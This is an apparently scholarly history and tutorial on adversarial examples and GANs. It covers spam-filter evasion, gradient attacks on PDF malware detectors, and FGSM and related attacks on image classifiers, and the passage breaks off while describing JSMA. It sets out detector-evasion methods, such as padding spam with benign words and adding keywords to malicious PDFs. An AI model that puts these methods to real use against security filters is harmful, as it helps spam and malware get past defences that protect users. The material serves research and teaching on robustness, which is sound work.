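# From adversarial examples in image recognition to GAN-based attacks

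## Adversarial examples and generative adversarial networks: the ideas needed

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it even though its true class has not changed. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known case, a photograph of a panda. An image-recognition network labels the original correctly, but labels it a gibbon with high confidence once someone adds a faint computed pattern.

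A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained together to produce new data, such as photo-like images of faces that belong to no real person. One network makes samples and the other learns to tell those samples from real data. The method dates from 2014, and researchers have used it to make adversarial examples since 2016.

GAN-based attacks may have grown out of the work on image classifiers and spread from there to malware, speech and text. They may also have roots in computer security, where people had long been disguising spam and malicious programs from filters. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is consistent with either account. It traces adversarial attacks to work from 1988 and to spam filters in 2004, but it also says that researchers extended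 the concept of adversarial examples from computer vision to audio, text and cybersecurity.

### Classifiers, losses and two kinds of gradient

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $x$ is a list of 150,528 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The probabilities also depend on a second list of numbers, the weights $\theta$, which are learned during training.

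The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The common cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class $y$. This loss is about 0.11 if the probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01.

The gradient of the loss gives, for each adjustable number, the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. In training, the engineer holds the input fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$, and moves the weights a small step against it to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and increase the loss by moving the input a small step along the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$. Backpropagation computes both gradients.

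A toy classifier with two inputs and two weights illustrates the difference. It computes a score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and uses the logistic function to turn the score into a probability $p$ of the true class. The gradient of the loss is $-(1-p)\,x$ with respect to the weights and $-(1-p)\,w$ with respect to the input. With weights $(3, -2)$ and input $(1, 1)$, the score is 1 and $p$ is 0.73, so the classifier is right. The input gradient is about $(-0.81, 0.54)$, so the loss rises if $x_1$ goes down and $x_2$ goes up. Moving each by 0.3 in those directions gives the input $(0.7, 1.3)$, a score of $-0.5$ and a $p$ of 0.38, so the classifier is now wrong even though its weights haven't changed.

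Lecture notes from MIT put the general attack in one line. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$, out of a set $\Delta$ of changes small enough to count, that makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \mathcal{L}(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y).$$

### The vocabulary of attacks

In the NIST taxonomy, an attack that uses adversarial examples is an evasion attack, because it targets a model that has already been trained and deployed. Tampering with the training data is a poisoning attack. Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example as a modified test sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. Wiyatno and colleagues add that it must still resemble a valid input to a human. Images need a condition like this because if an attacker changes a picture of a panda until it really shows a gibbon, a model that labels it "gibbon" is correct.

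Researchers usually enforce the condition with a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, which caps the size of the change as measured by a chosen norm. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an $L_\infty$ budget means that no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The $L_2$ norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, use the common $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255, or 16 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

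Two changes to an image can rank in opposite orders under the two norms. Changing all 150,528 values by 16/255 stays within the $L_\infty$ budget but has an $L_2$ norm of about 24. Changing one value from 0 to 1 has an $L_2$ norm of only 1, but its $L_\infty$ norm is almost sixteen times the budget. Neither norm measures what a person would notice, so the MIT notes treat the choice of $\Delta$ as specific to each kind of data. The question is different for computer programs, because changing one byte may stop a program from running.

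An untargeted attack succeeds if the model picks any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand. Slides from the University of Oslo (2021) describe a simple targeted attack. It starts from the original image and repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to the pixels, until that class has the highest score. The fast gradient sign method, which produced the gibbon label, takes a single step.

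These methods require access to the model. In the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. Computing an input gradient requires only the architecture and the weights, and much of the image literature uses "white-box" to mean just that. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the model, but may be able to send it inputs and see the class scores or only the final label. An attacker with no access at all can attack a surrogate, a model of their own that stands in for the target, and rely on the results to transfer. The taxonomy calls everything in between "gray-box", such as an attack by someone who knows the architecture but not the weights.

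The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of adversarial inputs that the target gets wrong. For a set $\mathcal{A}$ of such inputs, Wang and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\mathcal{A}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{x_i^{adv}\in\mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\big),$$

where $f(\cdot)$ now stands for the predicted label and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when that label is wrong. An attack success rate of 90% is thus the same result as a remaining accuracy of 10%, and papers on defences tend to report the latter. For a targeted attack the natural count is stricter, since only the chosen class qualifies. A rate means little without the budget, the kind of access and the kind of goal beside it.

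### How a GAN works

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) describes a way to train a network to produce realistic data without a formula for the probability of each possible image. The generator $G$ turns a vector $z$ of random numbers, drawn from what is now generally called the latent space, into a sample $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample and returns the probability that it came from the real data. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

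One formula governs both networks:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

The first term is the average of $\log D(x)$ over real data, and it is high when the discriminator gives real samples a probability near 1. The second is high when the discriminator gives generated samples a probability near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise $V$ and the generator's weights to lower it. Since the generator appears only in the second term, it can lower $V$ only by producing samples that $D$ classifies as real. The generator receives no real images, only the gradient that flows back through the discriminator.

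The two networks take turns:

1. Draw a batch of random vectors and a batch of real examples.
2. Holding $G$ fixed, move the weights of $D$ one step up the gradient of $V$.
3. After $k$ such rounds, draw new random vectors and, holding $D$ fixed, move the weights of $G$ one step down the gradient of the second term.
4. Start again.

Goodfellow and colleagues used $k=1$, the cheapest option.

They also proved what the ideal outcome is. Write $p_g$ for the distribution of generated samples. For a fixed generator, the formula at each point $x$ has the form $a\log t + b\log(1-t)$, with $a = p_{data}(x)$, $b = p_g(x)$ and $t = D(x)$, and this expression peaks at $t = a/(a+b)$. So the best discriminator is

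$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{data}(x)}{p_{data}(x)+p_g(x)}.$$

Substituting $D^*$ into the formula gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. This divergence measures how much the distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best when it reproduces the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator then returns ½ for every input.

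The proof of convergence assumes that the generated distribution can be changed freely and that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. Real networks can represent only some distributions, and training adjusts their weights rather than the distribution directly. In the later conference version of the paper, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues say that in practice "the proofs do not apply", and justify the method by how well such networks tend to work.

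Ordinary training minimizes a single loss. Training a GAN means finding a saddle point, which is a minimum for one network and a maximum for the other, and one way it can fail is that gradient steps don't reach that point. A simple example is $V = ab$, where one player adjusts $a$ to lower $V$ and the other adjusts $b$ to raise it. The saddle point is at $a = b = 0$. The pair $(a,b)$ spirals away from it if both players take gradient steps simultaneously, and circles it without reaching it if they alternate with small steps.

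The generator's gradient can also become very small early in training, when its samples are poor. The discriminator then gives them probabilities near 0, where $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ is almost flat with respect to the discriminator's raw score. If $D$ ends in a logistic function, as is usual, and $D(G(z))$ is 0.01, this slope has size 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has a slope of 0.99 at the same point and so gives a gradient 99 times larger in the same direction.

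A third failure comes from training the generator too long against an outdated discriminator. Once the generator finds one sample that fools the discriminator, it may map many different random vectors to that same output. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "the Helvetica scenario", but it is now usually called mode collapse. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Gulrajani and colleagues later stabilised a variant called the Wasserstein GAN by penalising the size of the discriminator's gradient with respect to its input, instead of clipping the discriminator's weights as the original Wasserstein GAN did.

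A GAN's generator must also produce output that can vary continuously, because it learns from gradients that pass through that output. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that GANs "cannot model discrete data". This restriction matters for attacks outside image recognition. Pixel values are close enough to continuous, but a word in a sentence or a function call in a program is either present or absent. Anyone who builds an attack like MalGAN, which targets malware detectors, has to work around this.

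A plain GAN does not let its user control what it generates. A conditional GAN gives both networks an extra input $c$, so that the generator learns the distribution of $x$ given $c$. The condition may be a class label, such as "cat", or a whole image. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, shows image-conditioned GANs that turn satellite photographs into maps and sketches into photorealistic pictures. Attacks need an image as the condition because an attacker generally starts from a particular image and wants an altered version of it.

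### Two meanings of "adversarial"

In the phrase "adversarial example", the adversary is an attacker who varies the input to a trained model while the model's weights stay fixed. The adversaries in a "generative adversarial network" are two networks trained against each other in a single procedure, which aims to produce a good generator rather than to attack a system.

People confused adversarial examples with generative adversarial networks (GANs) early on. In the conference version of the GAN paper, Goodfellow and colleagues included a paragraph to distinguish them, describing adversarial examples as mainly a tool for analysing how networks behave, not a way to train a generative model. The June 2014 preprint has no such paragraph and does not cite the work on adversarial examples. This is a little surprising, since Goodfellow was a co-author of *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*,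 the paper by Szegedy and colleagues that named adversarial examples.

The GAN paper gives little support for the idea that one line of work led to the other, although they share an author. Its conference version names Schmidhuber's predictability minimization, from 1992, as the most relevant earlier work with competing networks. A missing citation cannot rule out an influence, but neither idea requires the other, since the Oslo recipe needs no generator and a GAN can learn to draw digits without a classifier to fool.

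Goodfellow and colleagues warned that adversarial examples might make GAN training inefficient. These examples show that a network can confidently recognise a class in an image with none of the features a person would look for, so a generator might get past its discriminator with meaningless patterns instead of realistic pictures. The worry makes sense given how the generator learns. The overview *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) describes freezing the discriminator while the generator trains to lower the discriminator's accuracy. During the freeze, the generator is in effect attacking a fixed classifier. Someone who wants to attack a real classifier can put it in the discriminator's place.

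The term "adversarial training" has the same double meaning. Wiyatno and colleagues note that in the literature on attacks it refers to a defence, in which engineers add adversarial examples to a classifier's training data so that it learns to resist them. In the GAN literature it means training two networks against each other. From here on, the term refers to the defence.

### One search per input, or one network for all inputs

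The Oslo recipe starts from scratch with each image, so what the attacker learns about one image does not help with the next. Wang and colleagues allow 10 steps per image for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones, and each step takes at least one forward and one backward pass through a model. For their test set of 1,000 images, that is at least 10,000 gradient computations for untargeted attacks and 300,000 for targeted ones.

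The alternative is to train an attack generator, a network $G_\varphi$ with weights $\varphi$ that takes in an image and returns the change to make to it. The attacker adjusts $\varphi$ so that the target's loss is high on average over a whole training set:

$$\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x+G_\varphi(x)),\,y)\big] \quad\text{with}\quad \|G_\varphi(x)\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

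Training the generator still uses gradients. In the white-box case, they run back through the fixed classifier to its input, as in the Oslo recipe. From there they continue into the generator's weights, whereas the pixel-by-pixel attack stops at the input. After training, each new image takes one forward pass through $G_\varphi$, and the attacker no longer needs the target model.

However, the attacker must train the generator in advance, and its attacks are, in theory, no stronger than those found by a perfect search for each image. For any one image, the best change within the budget raises the loss of the model under attack at least as much as the generator's output does. Real searches are imperfect, though, and the argument does not apply when the attacker targets a different model from the one they optimised against or has little time per image.

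The NIST glossary defines a "functional attack" as one optimised for a set of data rather than for each data point. Vassilev and colleagues apply the term to universal perturbations, which are single fixed patterns that fool a classifier when added to most images. An attack generator also fits the definition, but it is more flexible because it can produce a different change for each image.

An attack generator can be trained without a discriminator, as in the formula above, where the budget alone keeps the change small. The attack becomes GAN-based when its designer also trains a discriminator, for example to make the altered images look more like real ones, as in AdvGAN, an attack on image classifiers.

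## Evading spam filters and image classifiers, 2004–2013

### Adding good words to spam

By 2004, many people filtered their email with classifiers that learned from examples of spam and of legitimate mail, known as "ham", and spammers were altering their messages to get past them. These filters usually treated a message as a bag of words and ignored word order. A naive Bayes filter, one of the most widely used kinds, gives each word $w$ a fixed weight,

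$$\log\frac{P(w\mid\text{spam})}{P(w\mid\text{ham})},$$

and adds up the weights of the words it finds. In the simplest version, a total above zero means spam.

Suppose the filter gives "winner" a weight of +3, "portfolio" +2, "meeting" −2 and "campus" −4. A stock tip containing "winner" and "portfolio" scores 5, so the filter blocks it. Appending "campus" lowers the score to 1, and appending "meeting" lowers it further to −1, so the filter delivers the message. The sales pitch still reads as it did before. The spammer could also misspell "winner" as "w1nner", which removes its weight, and then appending "campus" alone would be enough. The gradient of this score with respect to the input is the list of weights. These are the same for every message, so the spammer can use the same words to lower the score of any spam message.

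Spammers do not normally know a filter's weights. At the 2004 Spam Conference at MIT, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, presented two ways to attack a filter without them. One was to add random words to the message. For the other, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times with different random words, and used the copies that got through to train an "evil" filter that helped him choose better words. This second filter was similar to the surrogate models used in later attacks. In Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), he wrote that the random words had failed and that the other attack had worked but was impractical. Good words could be easier to find, though. In a mailing-list post, *spam classification breaker* (2004), he reported that about 40% of the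 uncommon words he found near his own email address online were "pure ham".

In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu tested whether adding common English words to spam would get it past filters. They made 1,000 variants of one short spam message for each number of added words and ran them through two filters. With 100 common words added, SpamBayes classified 943 variants as legitimate and 57 as unsure. With 100 words from a dictionary, it classified none as legitimate, and with 400 it classified 858 as legitimate. The other filter, CRM114, caught every variant. The test was small, but it showed that the choice of words mattered more than the number added, and that an attack that worked on one filter could fail completely on another.

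In *Adversarial Classification*, Domingos (2004) presented a mathematical framework, developed with Dalvi and three other colleagues, that treats classification as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own costs. An exact solution would be an equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its strategy, but *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper on the same problem, notes that computing one is too complex in general. Dalvi and colleagues therefore worked out the adversary's best response to an ordinary naive Bayes filter, and then a filter that accounts for that response.

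Their adversary knew the filter perfectly, which Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered unrealistic. They asked how much an attacker has to learn about a classifier in order to beat it cheaply. Their attacker starts from the message $x^a$ that he would ideally send, and pays

$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x_i^a|$$

to send $x$ instead, where $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit. Lowd and Meek gave efficient algorithms for reverse-engineering linear classifiers and tested them on spam data. The stock tip above shows why linear filters give so much away. Once "campus" has brought its score down to 1, the spammer can add one candidate word at a time, and any word that gets the message through must have a negative weight.

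### Gradient descent on a detector's score

By 2013, some researchers thought nonlinear classifiers were safer because they have no fixed list of weights to discover. In the keynote lecture *Wild Patterns*, Biggio (2025) quotes evidence for this view from Šrndić and Laskov, who attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files. Their attack succeeded half the time against a linear version but with only 0.025% of malicious files against a nonlinear one. The nonlinear version was a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which lets the boundary curve.

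Šrndić and Laskov also co-wrote the paper that undermined this conclusion, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013). The team attacked nonlinear classifiers by following the gradient of the classifier's score, which they recomputed at every step. The classifier gives each input a score $g(x)$ and labels it malicious if the score is zero or more. The attacker starts from a malicious sample $x^0$ and looks for the lowest score within a distance $d_{\max}$ of it. He continues past the boundary because the defender could move the threshold slightly and catch a sample that had only just crossed it.

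Plain gradient descent can get stuck, or wander into a region that contains no training data. Training does little to fix the score in such a region, so a sample that beats the attacker's estimate of the classifier may fail against the real one. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term:

$$F(x)=g(x)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i:\,y_i=-1}k\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max}.$$

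The sum over $n$ benign samples estimates how densely benign data surround $x$. The kernel $k$ shrinks as $x$ gets farther from a benign sample $x_i$, at a rate set by $h$. In the PDF experiments, $k$ was $e^{-d/h}$, where $d$ is the distance in keywords and $h=10$, so $k$ was 0.37 for a benign file 10 keywords away and 0.007 for one 50 keywords away. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term relative to the classifier's score.

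Each step of the attack moves $x$ a fixed distance against the gradient of $F$. If the result is too far from $x^0$, the algorithm projects it back onto the edge of the permitted region. The algorithm stops when $F$ no longer falls noticeably. Keyword counts must be whole numbers, so the algorithm changes them by picking the permitted change that best matches the gradient's direction.

Biggio and colleagues called the added term "mimicry", after attacks that disguise malicious network packets as normal traffic. The term favors inputs that look legitimate, as the discriminator does in later GAN-based attacks such as AdvGAN. Both objectives therefore have one part to fool the target and another to resemble real data. But the density estimate in the mimicry term is a fixed formula that compares $x$ with stored samples feature by feature, whereas a discriminator learns what to compare and keeps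 learning as the generator improves. Biggio and colleagues also ran a separate search for every sample instead of training a generator.

Their image demonstration used handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, which are 28 by 28 pixels in shades of grey. They trained a linear SVM on 100 images to tell a 3 from a 7, and then altered a 3 until the classifier took it for a 7. The changes to pixel brightness could total up to 5,000 steps, about 2.5% of the largest change possible. Without mimicry, the final image looked only faintly like a 7. With mimicry ($\lambda=10$), the score fell more slowly, and the result looked like a mixture of the two digits. Enough mimicry would turn the 3 into a real 7, which would no longer be an adversarial example. A malicious PDF doesn't have this problem, because it can still carry its malicious code however closely it resembles a benign file.

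For the PDF experiments, Biggio and colleagues collected 500 malicious and 500 benign files and described each by how often about 100 structural keywords occurred in it. Removing an object from a PDF can corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so they allowed the attack only to increase the counts, by at most 50 in total. They set each detector to flag 0.5% of benign files by mistake. Adding 5 to 10 keywords got malicious files past the linear SVM almost every time. The attack usually kept adding the same keyword, "/Linearized", because its weight moved the score furthest toward benign.

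The SVM with an RBF kernel was harder to evade. The neural networks, which had a single hidden layer, seemed much more robust, but partly because descent on the score alone could hardly start. The gradient of such a network contains the factor $g(x)(1-g(x))$, which is close to zero when the network is confident. A GAN generator's gradient is weak early in training for the same reason. With $\lambda=500$, the density term gave the descent a direction, and evasion of the neural networks rose clearly. Evasion also rose for some of the RBF detectors but fell for the linear SVM, where the density term only made the path longer. An attacker who trained a surrogate on 100 files did almost as well as one who knew the detector.

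The experiments measured evasion on the keyword counts, and Biggio and colleagues argued that it would be straightforward to make a file that matched them. According to Biggio and Roli's survey *Wild Patterns* (2017), Šrndić and Laskov later used this attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

### Imperceptible changes that fool deep networks

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues studied what deep networks learn, not security. They argue in the first half of the paper that a single unit in a network is no more meaningful than a random combination of units. Biggio and Roli write that the group then looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer, and expected the background or the object's shape to change. Instead, the changes were almost invisible.

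For an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a chosen wrong label $l$, they posed the problem as

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

The last condition is the "box constraint", which keeps every pixel within the valid range. The condition on the label is hard to handle directly, so they replaced it with a penalty:

$$\min_r \; c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\,l)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

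They solved this with L-BFGS, an optimisation method that uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing and so usually needs fewer steps than plain gradient descent. A large $c$ keeps the change small but may not flip the label, while a small $c$ flips the label but may make the change larger than necessary, so the attack solves the problem for several values of $c$. They describe looking for the smallest $c$ that works, which seems to be a slip, since a smaller $c$ penalises the size of the change less. Carlini and Wagner state the aim more clearly in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), as finding the $c$ that yields the closest adversarial example.

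Szegedy and colleagues tried the method on small networks for MNIST and on AlexNet, a deep network trained on the photographs of the ImageNet dataset. They also tried it on a network with about a billion parameters that had learned from 10 million YouTube images without labels, after adding a classifier for cars on top. They report that they found a close adversarial example for every sample they tried. They measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel:

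| Network | Data | Average distortion | In steps of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, weak weight penalty | MNIST | 0.062 | 16 |
| Linear classifier, very strong weight penalty | MNIST | 0.14 | 36 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | MNIST | 0.058 | 15 |
| Classifier on top of an autoencoder | MNIST | 0.086 | 22 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.0065 | 1.7 |

The MNIST figures are the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy on the training set to zero. The AlexNet figure is an average over 64 images. In the paper's printed examples, AlexNet labels every altered picture an ostrich.

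Random noise did far less damage than adversarial changes. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in the network with two hidden layers of 100 units, although it was larger than the adversarial change that made the network wrong every time. In another test, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly.

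The result surprised people because their explanations of deep networks' success assumed that a network that classifies an image correctly will also classify correctly everything within a small distance of it. This seemed easier than recognising an object from a new viewpoint, which deep networks can do even when the new image is far from every training image, compared pixel by pixel. Szegedy and colleagues showed that the assumption fails. They suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely spread that there is one near almost every image. They offered this only as a possible explanation, and said that they did not deeply understand how often such examples occur.

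Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. The bounds for the eight layers with weights range from 2.75 to 11, and multiply to roughly 790,000. A large bound doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, because a real change may never be magnified that much, but a small one would have ruled them out. They proposed penalising these bounds during training. They also tried an early form of adversarial training on a small MNIST network, continually replacing the adversarial examples with new ones. Its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for ordinary training with a weight penalty and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units.

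### The priority question

Surveys of deep learning usually begin the history of adversarial examples with Szegedy and colleagues. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) credits them with introducing adversarial examples against deep neural networks, and *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) begins its account of attacks on classifiers with their method. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls their work the first attack on deep image classifiers.

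Biggio and Roli argue that the field began before 2014, the year the paper by Szegedy and colleagues appeared at a conference. They cite the spam work of 2004 and 2005, which they describe as the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers, and even earlier work in which fake fingerprints fooled biometric systems. They also cite a 2006 taxonomy of attacks and a 2007 workshop. Biggio was still making the case in 2025, with a slide headed "ML Security Did Not Start in 2014!"

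The dates support them. Biggio and colleagues presented their gradient attack in Prague in September 2013, three months before Szegedy and colleagues posted their preprint. Biggio has an interest in the matter as first author of the earlier paper, and both the survey and the lecture overstate one detail. They describe the digit experiment as an attack on a nonlinear classifier, but the SVM was linear, according to the 2013 paper. The PDF experiments, not the digit experiment, support the claim that the attack evaded nonlinear classifiers.

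The two sides disagree largely because they count different things. The surveys claim a first for *deep* networks, and the neural networks that Biggio and colleagues attacked had one hidden layer. Padded spam is an adversarial example under the NIST definition, but not if the alteration must also be too small to notice, since readers would notice a hundred extra words in a short email.

Nothing suggests that either 2013 paper drew on the other. Biggio and Roli describe a "parallel discovery" from different premises, and none of the thirteen works that Szegedy and colleagues cite is about security. Evasion attacks existed before the image work, which doesn't seem to have grown out of the security work.

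The spam researchers had contributed the idea of an adversary with costs and limited knowledge. Biggio and colleagues added a gradient attack that worked on any classifier with a differentiable score and could respect the rules of a file format. Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples and found that changes too small to see could fool the best image classifiers of the time, and that the same examples often fooled other networks. Their own figures show that a linear classifier needed almost the same distortion as a network with two hidden layers, so depth was not the cause. Goodfellow and his co-authors made this point in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), noting that people had often taken the results for a flaw specific to deep networks.

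The two attacks also have different objectives. Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label and looked for the smallest change that produced it, which measures how close an image is to being misclassified. Biggio and colleagues limited the size of the change and made the classifier as wrong as possible within that limit. Biggio and Roli argue that this second approach tests security better, because a real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works. An attack generator with a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ also takes the second approach.

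## Gradient-based attacks on image classifiers, 2014–2017

### One step along the sign of the gradient

The L-BFGS search that Szegedy and colleagues used was slow. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, timed it on a laptop at more than 4 seconds for one MNIST digit. It took more than 50 seconds for one image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. That is too long for anyone who wants to make fresh adversarial examples at every step of training. In December 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, replaced the search with a single formula, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

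$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient component, so every pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The toy classifier with weights $(3,-2)$ made a mistake after this kind of step, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The method requires one gradient computation per image.

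The formula comes from an argument about linear models. If a classifier's score is $w\cdot x$, adding $\eta$ to the input changes the score by $w\cdot\eta$. Within an $L_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$, the score increases most when $\eta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$, because no pixel's change then lowers the score. With $n$ weights of average absolute size $m$, the score increases by $\varepsilon m n$. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, $m = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ give an increase of $784 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.784$, although no pixel changes by more than 0.1.

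Random noise of the same size changes the score much less, because the contributions of different pixels mostly cancel. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.01 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the typical change in the score is $0.1 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.028$, which is 28 times smaller than the adversarial change. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it would be about 388 for a colour image with 150,528 values. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues found noise so much less harmful than adversarial changes.

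Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave almost linearly. Engineers favour nearly linear components, such as rectified linear units (ReLUs), because networks built from them are easier to train. If the loss is nearly linear around an image, one step computed from the gradient at that image should be enough to cause an error.

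With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A deeper "maxout" network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. This $\varepsilon$ allows a large change to each pixel, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people could still read the digits. For the panda image that was misclassified as a gibbon, $\varepsilon$ was only 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

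The linear account also contradicts Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples sit in tiny, densely spread pockets. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy moved one image along the sign direction by different amounts and found that the model misclassified it across a continuous range of those amounts. On this view, the direction matters more than the exact point, so a change that works on one image has a good chance of working on another.

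### Several smaller steps

A single large step goes wrong if the gradient changes along the way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore split it into small ones and recomputed the gradient after each:

$$x_0 = x,\qquad x_{N+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_N + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x_N, y))\big\}.$$

If a pixel has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, clipping reduces the change to $\varepsilon$. It also keeps the pixel within the valid brightness range. They set $\alpha$ to one brightness step out of 255 and chose the number of iterations by a rule of thumb, the smaller of $\varepsilon + 4$ and $1.25\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 16$, the attack therefore takes 20 gradient computations instead of one.

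They compared the methods on the Inception v3 network, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but larger budgets barely lowered it further until $\varepsilon$ reached 32. Beyond that, FGSM succeeded mostly by making the images unrecognisable even to people. The iterative attack lowered accuracy more than FGSM at every budget below 48, and left the images recognisable.

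ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them nearly alike, so an untargeted attack can succeed by changing the predicted label from one breed of sled dog to another. To cause more serious mistakes, Kurakin and colleagues added a targeted version. It picks the class $y_{LL}$ to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the original image, and subtracts the sign of the gradient of $\mathcal{L}(\theta, x_N, y_{LL})$ instead of adding the gradient for the true class. Even at small budgets, this version made the network misclassify most images.

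They also printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and classified the photographs. They made no attempt to help the alterations survive, yet many fooled the network. Wiyatno and colleagues note that FGSM images survived best and those made with the least-likely-class method worst. That fits the other results, since the iterative methods, though stronger on digital files, rely on finer patterns, which a camera blurs.

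Image researchers knew about the security work by this time. Kurakin et al. cite the 2004 spam paper by Dalvi et al. for the general problem, and list the 2013 evasion attack by Biggio et al. before the paper by Szegedy et al.

### Changing only a few pixels

FGSM and its iterative version change almost every pixel slightly. This suits photographs, but not inputs whose parts an attacker cannot freely adjust. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), which appeared before the iterative version, described an attack that changes only a few pixels, but by larger amounts. It aims to minimise the number of values that differ from the original, known as the $L_0$ norm of the change.

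Their attack, now usually called the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), differentiates the network's outputs instead of its loss. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives $\partial F_j/\partial x_i$, one for each class $j$ and pixel $i$. For a target class $t$, the attacker gives each pixel a score:

$$S_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

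and sets $S_i$ to zero if brightening the pixel would lower the target's output or raise the total of the others. A high score marks a pixel that helps the target and hurts its rivals.

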